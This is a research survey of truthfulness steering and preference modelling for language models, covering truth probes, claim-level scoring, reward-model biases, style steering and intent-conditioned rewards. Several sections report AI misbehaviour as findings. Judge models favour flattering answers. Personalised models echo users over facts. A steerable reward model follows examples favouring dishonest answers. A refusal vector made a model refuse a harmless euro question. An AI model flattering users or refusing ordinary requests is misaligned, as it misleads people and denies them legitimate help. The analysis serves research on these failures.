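If 70% of a model's beliefs are correct, raising honesty from 50% to 80% raises accuracy from 50% to 62%. Perfect honesty would raise it to 70%, the share of correct beliefs. If only 30% of the beliefs are correct, the same increase in honesty lowers accuracy from 50% to 38%, because some of the lies happened to be true.

So honesty steering helps most where the model knows something the labeller can't check, as might be the case with an expert-level proof. If asked how next year's vote on the bill will turn out, a model answering honestly could at best report its own uncertainty.

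### Probes with a "neither" class

A method has to detect uncertainty before it can report it, and a true/false probe has no category for uncertainty. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) added a third class, "neither", for statements that the model has too little information to accept or reject. They tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. The "neither" statements were about invented things, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

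Their method trains three linear probes, one each for true, false and neither, and combines the results into probabilities. It uses every token in a statement because the relevant information may not be in the last one. It also uses conformal prediction, which chooses a cutoff from labelled examples so that the set of labels it returns contains the right one at a guaranteed rate, such as 90%. A set containing both "true" and "false" means the probes can't distinguish between the two.

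Ordinary true/false probes often labelled the invented statements true or false with high confidence, even when Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad allowed them to return an uncertain result. The three-class probe did better and transferred better to other topics. Its "true" and "false" directions were not exact opposites, so moving away from falsehood was not the same as moving toward truth. Steering with a mean difference uses a single direction for both. When the researchers steered with each direction, the three-class probe's "true" direction had a standardised effect of 0.439 on the probability of correct words, compared with 0.155 for the mean difference.

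A method like QRAE could use such a probe to reduce the edit or suggest abstention when "neither" is likely. However, the "neither" class covers what the model lacks information about, which may differ from what a labeller can't check. A model may strongly favour one answer to whether Bach is better than Mozart, which a labeller can't check, and may lack information about a small town that anyone could find on a map. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad note that invented names may not represent ambiguous or context-dependent facts well.

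### Training on checkable queries and hoping for transfer

The remaining option is to train only on checkable queries and hope that the edit also works on the rest. QRAE's results give some reason for caution, because about two thirds of its average gain disappeared when the dataset changed, even though the questions in all three datasets had checkable answers. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* reports that methods that train on easy tasks and apply the result to hard ones also face the same problems with competing features and normative questions.

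Researchers can test some kinds of transfer by treating checkable queries as if they were uncheckable. They could train an edit with labels from non-experts and have specialists grade the steered model's answers to harder questions. For forecasts, they could train on past events, record the steered model's answers about future events, whose outcomes it cannot have memorized, and wait for the results. No such test is possible for the question about Bach and Mozart, because no expert or future event will supply a correct answer.

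## Open-ended queries that truth does not rank

A traveller with five days in Japan asks for a plan. One answer splits the time between Tokyo and Kyoto, and another stays in Tokyo. A labeller could check every train time and opening hour in both plans and find no errors, but this would not rank them, because the better plan depends on the traveller, who might hate changing hotels. An open-ended query like this differs from an unverifiable one, where the labeller has no way to check the answer.

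Open-ended queries are common. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o sort short English queries that people had sent to GPT-4. It classed 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as having a single valid answer, so about three quarters were open-ended, though the exact share depends on the paper's filters and GPT-4o's judgement. More than half of the open-ended queries asked for creative writing, but nearly a quarter asked for an explanation of a concept, where answers can easily include false claims.

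### What a truth hierarchy does with two good plans

A labeller could put both plans in the truthful group. QRAE's truthful-over-untruthful loss uses only the group's average reward, so swapping the two plans' rewards would not change the loss. If no plan contains an error, the untruthful group is empty, and QRAE cannot compute this loss or the divergence that trains its head estimator.

The labeller could instead call one plan the best. Liao and colleagues define "best" by truth and comprehensiveness, and since both plans are true, only comprehensiveness can separate them. A labeller who likes full schedules might choose the busier plan. At the start of training, QRAE pushes toward that personal preference exactly as strongly as it pushes toward a true answer over a false one.

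Longer answers are also more likely to be labeled untruthful, because one false claim makes a whole answer untruthful by Lin and colleagues' standard. If each claim has an independent 98% chance of being true, a plan with 10 claims is entirely true 82% of the time, but one with 40 equally accurate claims is entirely true only 45% of the time. A steering vector trained on these labels could therefore push the model toward short answers.

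### Six statements from one piece of advice

Splitting an answer into statements shows which parts a correctness label can cover. Suppose the advice to visit both cities consists of the following.

| Statement | Label |
|---|---|
| 1. The fastest trains between Tokyo and Kyoto take a little over two hours. | True |
| 2. Kyoto used to be Japan's capital. | True |
| 3. A seven-day national rail pass costs less than a return ticket between the two cities. | False |
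| 4. The Fushimi Inari shrine will be quiet at 7 a.m. on your last day. | A probability, such as 0.7 |
| 5. Two days are enough for Kyoto. | None |
| 6. Kyoto is worth the trouble of changing hotels. | None |

Statement 3 is an error, and correcting it would improve the advice for almost anyone. Statement 4 is a forecast, so its label is a probability.

A label of 0.5 for statement 5 would be misleading. It could mean that half of all travellers find two days enough, but a reader would probably take it as doubt about a fact. Statements 5 and 6 are matters of preference, as are some choices that don't appear in any one statement, such as whether to mention Kyoto's history and whether to start with the train or the shrine.

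### Scoring long answers claim by claim

Claim-level scoring automates the factual part of this exercise. A language model splits an answer into short claims, searches for evidence on each, and judges whether the evidence supports it. The score is usually precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes several such systems. One, VeriScore, extracts only the verifiable claims, so it can score text that mixes facts with opinions. A faster version uses an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to extract and check all the claims in roughly one pass.

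In the Japan example, two of the three claims that can be checked now are true, which gives a precision of 67%. Adding three true facts about Japanese history would raise it to 83%, although the traveller would still be wrong about the rail pass. An answer with only statement 2 would score 100%.

Recall, the share of relevant facts that an answer includes, is meant to catch the omissions that precision ignores. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) retrieve documents about the query, extract reference facts from them, and have a judge model rate each fact's importance. Weighted recall counts each fact in proportion to its importance. Suppose three reference facts have weights of 1, 0.25 and 0.25, and an answer includes only the two minor ones. Its plain recall is 2/3, or 67%, but its weighted recall is 0.5/1.5, or 33%.

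The tested models often left out many of the reference facts. On varied writing instructions, GPT-4o mini had a precision of 33.4% and a plain recall of 7.2%. On a set of factual prompts, its recall (42.6%) was higher than its precision (38.6%). The precision figures probably understate accuracy, because most of the unsupported claims were missing from the retrieved documents rather than contradicted by them. Writing more can raise recall but lower precision. On the factual prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims per reference fact and had the highest recall of the six models but the lowest precision.

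Order and emphasis are harder to score. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) builds a test by rewriting television recaps and book summaries so that each claim stays correct but the story as a whole is wrong. A scorer that checks each claim separately cannot detect this error.

In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) try to score answers in a way that accounts for order and allows for equally good answers. Their benchmark, GAMUT, has 1,813 everyday questions, each with a checklist that human annotators verified. If a question asks for dishes that use a certain ingredient and seven would qualify, the main check might require any two, so answers that name different dishes can score equally. A separate check tests the sequence when order matters.

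Within each level of importance, a fully met check counts 1, a partly met one 0.5 and a missing one 0. A contradicted check adds −2 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator. An answer that meets three checks and misses a fourth scores 3/4, or 0.75. If it contradicts the fourth, it scores (3 − 2)/(3 + 2), or 0.20. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 14 models, at 58.7%.

Weighting facts by importance suits open-ended questions better than a flat list of facts, but somebody still has to decide what is important. The cost of a rail pass matters a lot to one traveller and little to another, so the weights can reintroduce personal taste.

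### Preference models reward surface traits

If two plans are both accurate, they can't be ranked by truth, but a preference model might still rank them. Preference models predict which answer people would prefer, and can be either reward models trained on human choices or judge models with instructions. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models respond to quality or to five surface traits: length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement and vagueness.

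For each trait, a language model rewrote answers to 100 queries to exaggerate the trait. It then rewrote each result back into a plain version, so that both answers in a pair showed the effects of rewriting. Three people compared each pair and decided by majority. The tests covered four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and three commercial judge models.

The preference models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. For reward models, the disagreement rate was above 50% on jargon and vagueness but about 15% on list formatting, which people also liked. The judge models chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people.

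Some of the 39.4% is probably noise, because three people are a small panel. If 60% of the population prefers one answer, a panel of three will choose the other 35% of the time, and even a perfect model of public taste would then seem wrong. But noise wouldn't make models consistently favour a trait that people don't. On average, a trait's presence correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

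The training data may explain part of this. When only one of two answers in the reward models' training data used jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time, and when only one used a list, they had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Reward models can turn such mild preferences into strong ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the models further on pairs in which the exaggerated answer was labeled as worse. This lowered the rate of conflict to 32.5% without hurting performance on a general benchmark.

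If a preference model with these biases picked the "best" answers for QRAE, training meant to make the policy truthful would teach it to favour jargon or vagueness. The biases may also affect truthfulness directly. When *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reduced reward models' biases toward certain formats, the language models trained on their choices became more truthful on TruthfulQA in three of four settings.

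### When people disagree with one another

People mostly agree about the answers in TruthfulQA. Lin and colleagues showed an outside reader a true and a false answer to each of 100 questions, and the reader disagreed with their labels on only 7. They suspect that the reader was mistaken on some of those 7.

Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements on answers to 50 open-ended prompts. Some people rated single answers from 1 to 5 and others compared pairs, with 25 people judging each item. People often disagreed about the pairs, and for some pairs their judgements were spread almost evenly over all the options.

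The researchers then compared the human judgements with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four judge models. The scores correlated substantially less with people's average ratings when answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. Any rater would show some of this drop for answers of similar quality, because small errors are enough to reorder answers that are nearly tied. Even so, preference models are least reliable when truth doesn't determine which answer is better and the choice depends on the model.

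A soft label can at least record the disagreement. If 13 of 25 people prefer the busier plan, a majority vote labels it the winner, whereas a soft label of 0.52 limits the margin to 0.08. But if those 13 love busy plans and the other 12 hate them, a nearly neutral model suits none of them especially well.

Rewarding one best answer could also make models more repetitive than they already are. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The 1,250 answers formed two main clusters, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers.

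### Political lean from truthfulness data

Truth labels can also affect questions they were not meant to cover. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets, including TruthfulQA and a set of science questions, and three Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They then used the trained models to score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics.

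The left-leaning statements had the higher average reward in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the gap was usually wider for larger models. The pattern was strong on labour unions and climate, but right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes.

Political content in the training data doesn't explain the result. It made up about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets, and the researchers removed what they found. They also trained a simple model that uses only short word sequences, to test whether true statements and left-leaning ones share a style. That model showed a similar lean on one dataset, which a language model had written, but not on the other three. Some of the political statements may contain factual claims, for example about the climate, in which case part of the lean would be accuracy. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, so its tendencies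 may also have contributed.

Later work points to pretraining as a possible source of the political lean, although none of it repeats the experiment. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) counts 1.66 to 6.29 times as many left-leaning as right-leaning documents in the training datasets it examines. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated with the models' stances at 0.88. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces reward models' values to pretraining as well. Truthfulness training might then strengthen a lean that was already there. This would fit with *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025), which reports that fine-tuning changes a model's political test scores whether or not the fine-tuning data is political.

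A simple left-right measure may also miss a lot. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models, trained on preferences rather than truth, with American survey answers. The models' preferences most closely matched the answers of people from the South and people with less formal education, and the ranking of groups was fairly consistent between models. A model's political lean can also depend on who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six chat models, including GPT-5, leaned left by default but moved right when the user was described as a conservative Republican.

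Fulay and colleagues tested reward models rather than steering. But a truthfulness vector comes from the same kind of true/false pairs, so it could also change a model's answers to political questions that have no correct answer.

### Steering toward a writing preference

A separate steering vector could supply taste if truth labels can't. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested this with 36 writing preferences on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each vector was the mean difference in activations between answers with and without a trait.

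Traits that affect a whole text, such as a formal tone or a step-by-step structure, were among the easiest to steer. Rhyme and screenplay format were among the hardest, perhaps because they matter more at some points in a text than at others. The researchers tuned each vector on short general questions and then tested it on summaries and emails. Many traits became much weaker, especially in summaries, although "tweet style" became much stronger. The two tests used different judge models and scales, which may account for some of the change.

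Real users have several preferences at once. Four ways of combining vectors were tested, including averaging them and adding each at a different layer. With every method, the traits became weaker as the number of vectors rose to four, and stronger edits made the text less coherent. Combining a taste vector with a truthfulness vector is therefore unlikely to give the full effect of each.

### How StyliTruth separates style from truth

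Style steering can also make answers less truthful, even when the style is unrelated to the facts. *StyliTruth* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) steered a 14-billion-parameter Qwen chat model to write like Shakespeare or like the classic Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. When asked which birds can add as well as humans, the Shakespearean version answered that parrots, magpies and canaries have some ability.

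The researchers trace the problem to attention heads that are sensitive to both style and truth. The mean-difference directions for style and truth overlap more in these heads than in others, so adding one also changes the other.

StyliTruth first uses probes to find the heads most sensitive to style and those most sensitive to truthfulness. In the heads that appear in both groups, it finds the K main directions along which stylised and ordinary answers differ. It removes these directions from the differences between truthful and untruthful answers, then finds the main directions of what remains, so the two sets of directions are at right angles. For example, if the style direction is (1, 0) and a truth difference is (0.6, 0.8), removing the style part leaves (0, 0.8). At each token, the method adds a style edit and a truthfulness edit, with strengths that depend on how far the activation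 is from the average stylised or truthful one.

The table shows results for the Chinese style. The style score multiplies style intensity, preservation of meaning and fluency, each between 0 and 1.

| Version | Style score | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|
| No directions (K = 0), in effect no steering | 0.004 | 68.1% |
| Style and truth steering without separation | 0.110 | 31.9% |
| Same strength at every token | 0.108 | 20.2% |
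| Full method (K = 64) | 0.155 | 50.0% |

Separating the directions recovers about half of the lost truthfulness, so style still reduces truthfulness considerably. In Shakespeare's style, 38.9% of the method's answers were truthful and informative, compared with 33.3% for the next-best method. All the truthfulness scores in the main comparison are multiples of 1/72, which suggests that the test had only 72 questions and that the 5.6-point lead amounts to four answers.

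The separation may also discard more information about truth than Shen and colleagues suggest. They estimate the share lost as K/d, where d is the number of dimensions in a head's activation, and call it negligible. But heads in this Qwen model have 128 dimensions, so their formula gives a loss of 50% at K = 64. Only the truth directions lose information, because the method removes style from truth. Removing truth from style instead would protect truthfulness but discard information about style.

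### Truth as a constraint on open-ended answers

Correctness labels can help remove false claims without ranking answers on their other differences. A researcher could pair the original Japan advice with a copy that corrects only statement 3, and label the corrected copy as better. That label holds whether the traveller prefers temples or nightclubs. The two versions share their itinerary, tone and nearly all their words, so most of the style should cancel when a steering method subtracts one version's activations from the other's.

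Two accurate plans would not form a pair. Pairing them with a soft label of 0.5 pulls the margin back to 0, which preserves whatever preference the reference model had between them. If they are left unpaired, another source of preference can determine which one the model favors.

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) applies a similar idea to rewards by combining human preferences with correctness checks. A language model looks for the main contradiction between two answers and writes search queries to resolve it. If the answers don't contradict each other, it returns an empty list. Only the preference part of the reward would then distinguish two accurate plans.

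Comparing each plan only with its own corrected version avoids the difficult comparison between different plans. A truth hierarchy would have to rank a dull plan with no errors above an excellent plan with one wrong opening time, even though the excellent plan may be more useful.

The main risk is that a model becomes vague, avoiding false claims by making fewer specific ones. The preference models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests would often reward this. Coverage checks like GAMUT's could counter it by requiring a minimum of useful content. Researchers would also have to test the edit on written answers, which the vector in the Gemini trial made slightly worse. They could score paired political statements before and after steering to see whether an edit trained only on corrected facts had also changed the model's opinions.

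## Making the ranking depend on the user's intent

Liao and colleagues end the QRAE paper by proposing future work on queries that a truth hierarchy can't rank. They plan to explore "dynamic preference modeling to adapt the hierarchy based on query intent or context", but give no design or experiment. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a steering method that does this, although researchers have built most of the parts separately.

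### Two preferences hidden in one label

Suppose someone types "Tell me about Atlantis". One answer explains that Plato described the island and that there is no evidence it existed. Another is a story about the island's last day. The better answer depends on why the person asked.

An intent-conditioned preference model gives each answer a reward r(a, q, i) that depends on the answer a, the query q and the intent i. Within one intent, the Bradley-Terry formula applies as before:

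P(A beats B | q, i) = σ(r(A, q, i) − r(B, q, i))

A labeller who sees only the query has to guess the intent. If p(i | q) is the probability of each intent given the query, the average preference is

P(A beats B | q) = sum over intents of p(i | q)·P(A beats B | q, i)

Suppose 60% of users want facts and 40% want a story. Users who want facts prefer the factual answer with probability 0.95, and users who want a story prefer the factual answer with probability 0.10. The average probability of preferring the factual answer across all users is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.61.

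| Users | Chance of preferring the factual answer | Best margin |
|---|---|---|
| Want facts | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Want a story | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| Everyone together | 0.61 | 0.45 |

Averaged over intents, the labels look careless. Two people who label this pair independently would agree only 52% of the time, and a mean difference built from such pairs would keep 22% of its length. But if the labellers knew the intent, they would agree 87% of the time, so most of the apparent noise comes from the missing intent. Collecting more labels without the intent would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.61.

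A soft label of 0.61 would suit neither group. A model that always gives the factual answer would match the user's preference 61% of the time, while a model given the user's intent could match it 93% of the time.

Averaging the rewards instead of the preferences gives a different result. The average margin is 0.6 × 2.94 − 0.4 × 2.20 = 0.89, which corresponds to a preference of 0.71. The two methods can also rank the answers differently. If 45% of users wanted facts, the story would rank higher by average preference (0.48 for the factual answer), but the factual answer would rank higher by average margin (+0.12), because users who want facts have the stronger preference. Anyone who combines intents therefore has to decide whether strong preferences should count for more.

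### Context-aware preference modelling

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) developed this approach for reward models. They treat a prompt as a partial description of an intent and average the rewards. They cite agreement rates between human annotators as low as about 65%, and attribute the disagreement partly to missing context.

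Their main theoretical result splits the error in a predicted margin into two parts. Let m be the true margin for an intent, m̂ the model's estimate of it, and p̂ the model's estimate of the intent's probability. Then

error ≤ sum of p·|m − m̂| + sum of |m̂|·|p − p̂|

The first sum measures how badly the model ranks answers when it is given the intent, and the second measures how badly it predicts the intent. Suppose a model estimates the Atlantis margins as 2.5 and −2.0 and the share of users who want facts as 80%. The first sum is then 0.35 and the second is 0.90, so better predictions of intent would help this model more than better rankings.

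To test the ranking part, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write over 20,000 examples in which the preferred answer changes with the context. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An answer about nutrition and history is preferred if the user is a student in a nutrition class, and an answer about sales is preferred if the user is a student entering a business competition. People agreed with at least 95% of a small sample of the labels. The table shows accuracy in percent when the context is a one-sentence criterion or a longer scenario.

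| Model | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70 billion parameters) | 51.6 | 92.5 | 81.1 |
| Mistral reward model (7 billion) | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 |
| The same, after training on reversal examples | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 |

The training data for the last row was made in the same way as the test data, which helped the result. On a dataset that other researchers built, the same training still raised accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7%.

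Models can also keep their usual ranking when the context calls for a different one. When Pitis and colleagues added an instruction to prefer bad answers, a 13-billion-parameter reward model still agreed with people's ordinary preferences on 71.9% of pairs from Chatbot Arena, compared with 77.1% without the instruction. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement dropped to 39.3%, but full compliance would have brought it close to 0.

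Guessing the context seems harder than using it. In another test on Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 read each prompt and both answers and wrote a plausible context. Adding this context raised the trained model's agreement with the real votes only from 77.2% to 78.1%. Agreement reached 90.9% when GPT-4 also saw which answer had won, but a context written that way may reveal the winner. A user's history helps more. For five invented users, accuracy rose from 52.8% with no profile to 76.2% with a profile inferred from 32 earlier choices. The true profile gave 80.3%.

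### Whether newer models follow a stated preference

Reward models trained for one universal ranking do poorly on subjective questions. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) compares seven of them. They scored between 59.0% and 84.1% on a standard benchmark, but only between 60.0% and 68.7% on subjective everyday questions without stated criteria. This is consistent with the Atlantis example, where a model that doesn't have the user's intent can score at most 61%.

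Stating the criteria doesn't fully solve this. *Omni-Reward* (2025) sorts test items by whether the stated criteria favor the answer a judge model would have chosen without them. Where they conflicted, GPT-4o mini's accuracy was 26.3% lower on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 18.5% lower.

Reward models can fail to learn a user's preferences from past choices too. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put a user's earlier comparisons in the prompt of reward models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. When they swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in those comparisons to describe a user with the opposite taste, 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. On one dataset, including the comparisons raised the smaller model's training accuracy from 48% to 97%, but its test accuracy was only 53%, so it had probably memorised details of the users' histories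 instead of learning their tastes.

The fix resembles a mean difference. For each past comparison, it subtracts the activation on the rejected answer from the activation on the chosen one, then uses the sum of these differences to adjust a few of the reward model's weights. Reversing all the labels therefore reverses the adjustment exactly. After the labels were reversed, 78% of the correct predictions changed, and test accuracy on the same dataset rose to 75%. Accuracy on the other two datasets was only 61% to 65%.

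### A-IPO: inferring the intent from the prompt

Adaptive Intent-driven Preference Optimization (A-IPO; Wang, Ali and colleagues, 2025) infers the user's intent and uses it to train the model that writes the answers. A language model first picks out the key elements of a prompt, lists possible values for each, and breaks the prompt into smaller questions. For example, one prompt asks which drink most likely caused Ali Khalid's fatty liver disease. The possible values for the name include "Muslim", which would make alcohol a less likely cause.

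The method then retrieves related text from Wikipedia, and a fact-checking model keeps only the sentences that it verifies as true. A small classifier reads what is left and predicts the intent. The last step is a version of Direct Preference Optimization that gives the language model the predicted intent i as an extra input and adds a term to the reward:

r(a, q, i) = β·log(π(a | q, i)/π_ref(a | q, i)) + λ·similarity(a, i)

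With λ = 0.5, the margin between a preferred answer with a similarity of 0.7 and a dispreferred one with 0.2 would increase by 0.25. The paper proves that this shift lowers the loss whenever the preferred answer is closer to the intent than the dispreferred one.

However, a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean more learning. The two answers in a training pair are fixed texts, so the shift is a constant unless the similarity measure depends on the model in training. In the proofs, the shift is inside the logistic function, where it would reduce the slope at a margin of 0 from 0.50 to 0.44, so the model would learn slightly less from the pair. The stated training objective puts the term outside the function, where a constant has no effect on the slope. If the term helps, it may do so by improving the representation of the intent.

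The experiments use GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, and Pythia, with 2.8 billion. Real-pref contains 7,303 prompts about topics such as food, religion and music, with 231 intents. Attack-pref contains 6,758 prompts, many with an irrelevant question inserted to distract the model. GPT-4 judged the answers. The table includes GDPO, an earlier method that predicts how beliefs are distributed among groups of people and conditions its answers on those beliefs.

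| Measure (%) | Untuned | DPO | GDPO | A-IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against reference answers, GPT-2 | 43.3 | 58.6 | 61.8 | 68.1 |
| Wins against reference answers, Pythia | 29.7 | 31.9 | 38.9 | 41.6 |
| Resisted the distraction, GPT-2 | 17.8 | 66.8 | 68.1 | 73.5 |
| Resisted the distraction, Pythia | 19.4 | 41.1 | 60.3 | 71.6 |

The paper's main result is a 24.8-point gain in win rate over the untuned GPT-2, but the gain over DPO is 9.5 points. Replacing the inferred intent with a fixed average intent lowered the tuned GPT-2's win rate to 58.4%, about the same as DPO, so the inferred intent accounts for the whole advantage over DPO. Removing the similarity term lowered the win rate to 62.1%.

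The prompts in these tests are easier to interpret than "Tell me about Atlantis" because GPT-4 wrote each Real-pref prompt from a chosen intent and was told to include clues to it. The classifier then identified the intent 92.2% of the time. Each prompt also has only one preferred answer, so the dataset can't show whether the ranking reverses when the intent changes. A third dataset treats the most popular answer to each American survey question as the preferred one, which is an odd choice because the method is meant to protect minority views.

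The fact-checking only filters the text from which the classifier infers the user's intent. No step checks the model's answers, and the reported measures do not include factual accuracy. The limits that Wang and colleagues list include ambiguous prompts, unreliable fact-checking or retrieval, extra computation and bias.

### Steering that depends on the query

All of these methods train a language model's weights or a reward model. Steering has some of the same parts, beginning with a switch. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, add a steering vector d only when the activation z resembles a second vector c, which represents a type of query:

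z′ = z + f·α·d, where f = 1 if the cosine similarity between z and its projection onto c exceeds a threshold, and f = 0 otherwise

If z is (3, 4) and c points along the first axis, the projection is (3, 0) and the similarity is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the method would steer. To find c for harmful requests, Lee and colleagues contrasted 4,050 generated requests in 45 categories with ordinary instructions. They then used a search to choose the layer and the threshold. In one example, a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model refused to name two countries that use the euro when a refusal vector was applied to every request. When the vector was applied only to requests that met the similarity condition, the model answered, though it named the European Union as one of the countries.

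Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, come closer to choosing between truth and a user's wishes. They found that models that read a user's history before answering often repeat what the user has said instead of the facts. They train a probe to estimate the probability that personalisation is distorting a factual answer. If the estimate is high, their method subtracts the change in activations that the history caused, and if it is low, the method makes a small edit towards either factual or personal answers.

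The test has 500 questions that need the history and 500 factual ones that don't. The table gives accuracy in percent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that receives a profile of the user.

| Version | Personal questions | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised model | 47.2 | 17.2 |
| Small edits only | 48.4 | 20.8 |
| Removal only | 37.6 | 80.8 |
| Both | 46.4 | 75.2 |

So one model can keep most of its personalisation and recover most of its factual accuracy, at least when each question clearly calls for one or the other.

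The vector itself can also depend on the user and the query. *FleetPilot* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) runs a user's past question and answer through the model twice, once with context relevant to that user and once with irrelevant context. The difference between the two runs gives a vector, and because the answer is the same in both, its wording mostly cancels out. For a new query, the method retrieves the most similar past interactions and combines their vectors. It learns what the user tends to want and uses no truth labels.

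### A sketch of intent-conditioned steering

These parts suggest how to build what Liao and colleagues proposed. The design below is meant to do that, but nobody has tested it.

The labeller would first write down the plausible intents for each training query, then rank the answers separately for each.

| Level | The user wants facts | The user wants a story |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Explains the legend's origin and the lack of evidence | A vivid story, clearly told as fiction |
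| Acceptable | Says only that Atlantis is a legend | A dull story |
| Unacceptable | Says that archaeologists have found the city | A lecture on Plato, or a story with a false historical note |

QRAE's two losses could then work unchanged within each column, but its policy would need the intent as an extra input. The query, which the policy already adapts to, is the same in both columns, and only the ranking differs. Without the extra input, the two rankings would pull the edit in opposite directions, and training could at best find the average. The head estimator would need the intent too, because the acceptable and unacceptable clusters would contain different answers for each intent. Two intents would roughly double the labelling work, though many answers could appear in both rankings.

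A classifier would estimate the user's intent from the activation at the end of the query. A simpler version would keep only the truth hierarchy and multiply the steering strength by the probability that the user wants facts. For the Atlantis question, the truthfulness edit would have 60% of its full strength. That could produce a story mixed with factual caveats, which would satisfy neither users who want facts nor users who want fiction. A threshold like Lee and colleagues' would at least produce one kind of answer, but asking the user would often be better.

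A fair test would use queries for which the ranking of answers reverses when the intent changes, as in the pineapple example. It should also rephrase each stated intent, as *RMGAP* (2026) does to see whether reward models keep the same ranking. The most important comparison is with an unsteered model whose prompt includes the intent. Most chat models will write a story when a user asks for one, so steering would have to improve on prompting alone.

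### If the intent is misread

If the classifier identifies each Atlantis intent correctly with probability c, and the model answers accordingly, the answer matches the user's preference with probability 0.07 + 0.86c. Always giving facts matches it with probability 0.61, so using the classifier does better only when c is above 0.63. A-IPO's classifier reached 92% accuracy on its own dataset, and at that accuracy the probability of a match would be 0.86.

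Telling a story to a user who wanted facts is worse than giving facts to a user who wanted a story, because the first user might believe the story, while the second can ask again. If it is five times as bad, the model should tell a story only when the chance that the user wants one is above 5/6, or about 83%.

Sun and colleagues' method works much better when the probe reads the query correctly. When they replaced the probe's estimates with random ones in the setup from the table above, the average of the two scores fell from 60.8% to 17.2%, below the 32.2% without their method. In three other setups with the same model, using random estimates still beat not using the method, but scored 23 to 27 points lower than using the trained probe's estimates.

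Some misreadings would also be offensive. Inferring a religion from the name Ali Khalid may give the right answer more often than ignoring the name, but it will be wrong about many people. A-IPO's instructions forbid asserting a religion from a name alone, and its ethics statement warns of stereotypes. One way to train better inference is to reward a model when the intent it writes down matches one written by a person, as *Paved with True Intents* (2026) does for safety classification. But that works only if the prompt contains enough information for a person to infer the intent.

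### If the user wants a falsehood

Some users want to be told they are right, and a preference model that conditions on intent can learn this preference as easily as any other. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that infers the desired standard from examples. When the examples favoured more harmful or dishonest answers, the model followed that preference with up to 89% accuracy. This result does show flexibility, as the paper says, but the same flexibility would let the model rank flattering answers higher.

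Sun and colleagues found some evidence of the possible harm in a simulation where small language models played users learning facts from larger ones. The simulated users' accuracy was 10.5% lower on average when the larger model was personalised. Correcting the personalisation recovered about 7 points. Real people may be easier or harder to mislead than the simulated users, which were models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

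A natural defence is to hold factual claims to the same standard whatever the intent, and let the intent rank everything else. For example, an answer's score could be

score(a, q, i) = u(a, q, i) − λ·(expected number of false factual claims in a)

where u measures how well the answer suits the intent and λ is the same for every intent. Take a user who believes that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis and wants agreement. Suppose an answer that agrees has u = 3 and a polite correction has u = 1. If the correctness labels give the first answer's claim a 0.95 chance of being false and the second's a 0.05 chance, then with λ = 4 the scores are −0.8 and 0.8, and the correction wins. With λ below about 2.2, flattery would win.

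This only works if the labels are good. If the labeller partly believed the misconception and gave the agreeing answer only a 0.5 chance of being false, that answer would score 1.0 and rank above the correction even with λ = 4.

The user's intent also affects whether a sentence counts as a factual claim. "The city sank in a single night" is fine in a story but false in an answer about history. Someone who wants a fake news report could exploit this by calling it fiction. A labeller could guard against this by judging how the answer would read to someone who hadn't seen the request, although this would also penalise some good satire.

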